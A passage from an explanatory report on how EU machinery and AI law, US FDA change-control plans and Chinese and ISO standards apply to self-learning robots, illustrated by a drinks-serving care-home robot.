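The narrow view seems to fit the text better, but its result is awkward because the rule on task and movement space also applies only to self-evolving machines. The rule would cover a robot that learns one harmless preference but might not cover one with a frozen general-purpose model, even though that robot might respond to any instruction. The second robot's manufacturer would still have to meet the general requirements for control systems. The drinks robot is self-evolving on either view because it keeps what staff teach it.

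### AI rules move into machinery law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds further duties for high-risk AI. An AI system in a product counts as high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself a regulated product, and if the law on that product requires an independent assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore affects these duties too.

Whether a system is self-evolving doesn't always decide whether it is high-risk. Part B of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists products, including protective devices that detect people, that need an independent check unless the manufacturer fully applies suitable official standards. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these products meet the second condition for high-risk status even if the manufacturer uses the standards and avoids the check. On that reasoning,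 a frozen neural network sold as a protective device could be high-risk.

Until July 2026, manufacturers of such machinery expected to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the AI Act's duties therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, though the Act still determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

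The new requirements could improve disclosure because they must reflect the AI Act's rules on instructions, which require providers to state a system's known limitations and any changes to its performance that they have determined in advance. That would bring the law much closer to requiring a statement of how a robot may change. But the information would go to the care home, not its residents, and would cover only high-risk systems. A drinks robot with a fixed, conventional safety filter might not contain a high-risk system.

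Trade unions object to the move. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation argues that it leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. The move causes less delay than this suggests, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all such products from August 2027 to August 2028. Workers lose a year through that postponement, and the move itself creates a gap only if the Commission is late. The Confederation has a stronger argument when it says that nobody knows how completely the safeguards will carry over. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP also says that the outcome depends on what the delegated act contains. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

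### Robots in private homes

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home is normally excluded. A robot that carries drinks in a private flat may be too, although it is debatable whether a machine with an arm that does many kinds of housework is a household appliance. The exclusion does not cover the same robot when it is sold for use in care homes.

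If a home robot is excluded, its manufacturer has no duty under this law to define a task and movement space, explain planned actions or prevent dangerous changes during learning. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI may not apply either. The European Commission expects most AI in smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk category, because a fault in a device such as a thermostat usually causes only discomfort. A faulty robot arm can injure somebody, so a home robot could meet the first condition for high-risk AI. But manufacturers of radio equipment can generally assess the safety of their own products, so the robot may not meet the second condition, however dangerous it is.

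The EU's General Product Safety Regulation fills part of the gap. It requires consumer products to be safe and lists learning functions among the features to consider when assessing their safety, but it has no equivalent of the rule on task and movement space. A frail person could therefore have weaker legal protection from a learning robot at home than in a care home, where staff can intervene.

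### The unfinished guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, which could clarify "self-evolving" and the task and movement space. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes the progress of the Commission's guide as of 11 November 2026. The Commission's expert group had approved four chapters on 5 November, covering control systems and protection against tampering, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The control-system chapter explains the parts of section 1.2.1 about outside interference and logs, but not the task and movement space. The guide's editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The Commission aimed to publish the whole guide by the end of the year, weeks before the law applies.

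Even a finished guide won't bind anyone. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that the Commission confirmed the guide is purely supportive. When the group discussed an ambiguity about seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide said. Courts would treat the term "self-evolving" the same way. Until a court or an amendment settles its meaning, a cautious manufacturer can take a frozen safety network to a notified body or use a sensor that involves no machine learning.

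### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

American medical-device law has a more developed way to handle planned changes. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

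A similar plan would suit a drinks robot, although it is not a medical device. The plan might let the usual stopping distance vary between 50 centimetres and 1.5 metres, and require a set number of trials before each release and a return to the old version if the new one fails. Reducing the minimum to 40 centimetres would need a new application. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that adapt one device to the place where it works, which is roughly what staff corrections do.

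The American law also lets the FDA require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The Machinery Regulation has no express counterpart. It treats planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones, but nobody outside the company approves the plan before the robot goes on sale unless a notified body is involved.

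Such plans work best for a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a plan can easily include a change in how far away the robot stops, between 50 centimetres and 1.5 metres. If the robot learns whatever staff teach it, nobody could list the changes, so the plan would have to describe limits on the result.

### Standards in China and at ISO

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. Their common tests help buyers compare robots, but a robot's results may no longer hold after an update. The standards also recommend a speed near people, and a manufacturer could keep a robot within it, however much the robot learns, by enforcing it with a fixed controller. A Chinese ethics standard is still a draft, so manufacturers can't yet claim to comply with the final version.

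Of the standards published by ISO, the international standards body, ISO 13482 is the most relevant to the drinks robot. It dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. The industrial standard, ISO 10218, does not cover them. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, as humanoids do.

ISO is also revising ISO 12100, its general standard on risk assessment for machinery. The European Commission's minutes record a French objection that the draft would allow alternatives to physical guards where the Machinery Regulation requires barriers. Other participants argued that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The outcome could affect any robot that hands objects to people, because a barrier between them would prevent the handover.

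ISO's technical report on machine learning gives advice but sets no requirements. DIN's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2022) is the German edition. The report explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment, but only for machines designed to act within specific limits. It doesn't cover safety sensors that use AI. A manufacturer can therefore use it to assess a drinks robot that already has a half-metre limit, but not to show that a neural network can detect the people the limit protects.
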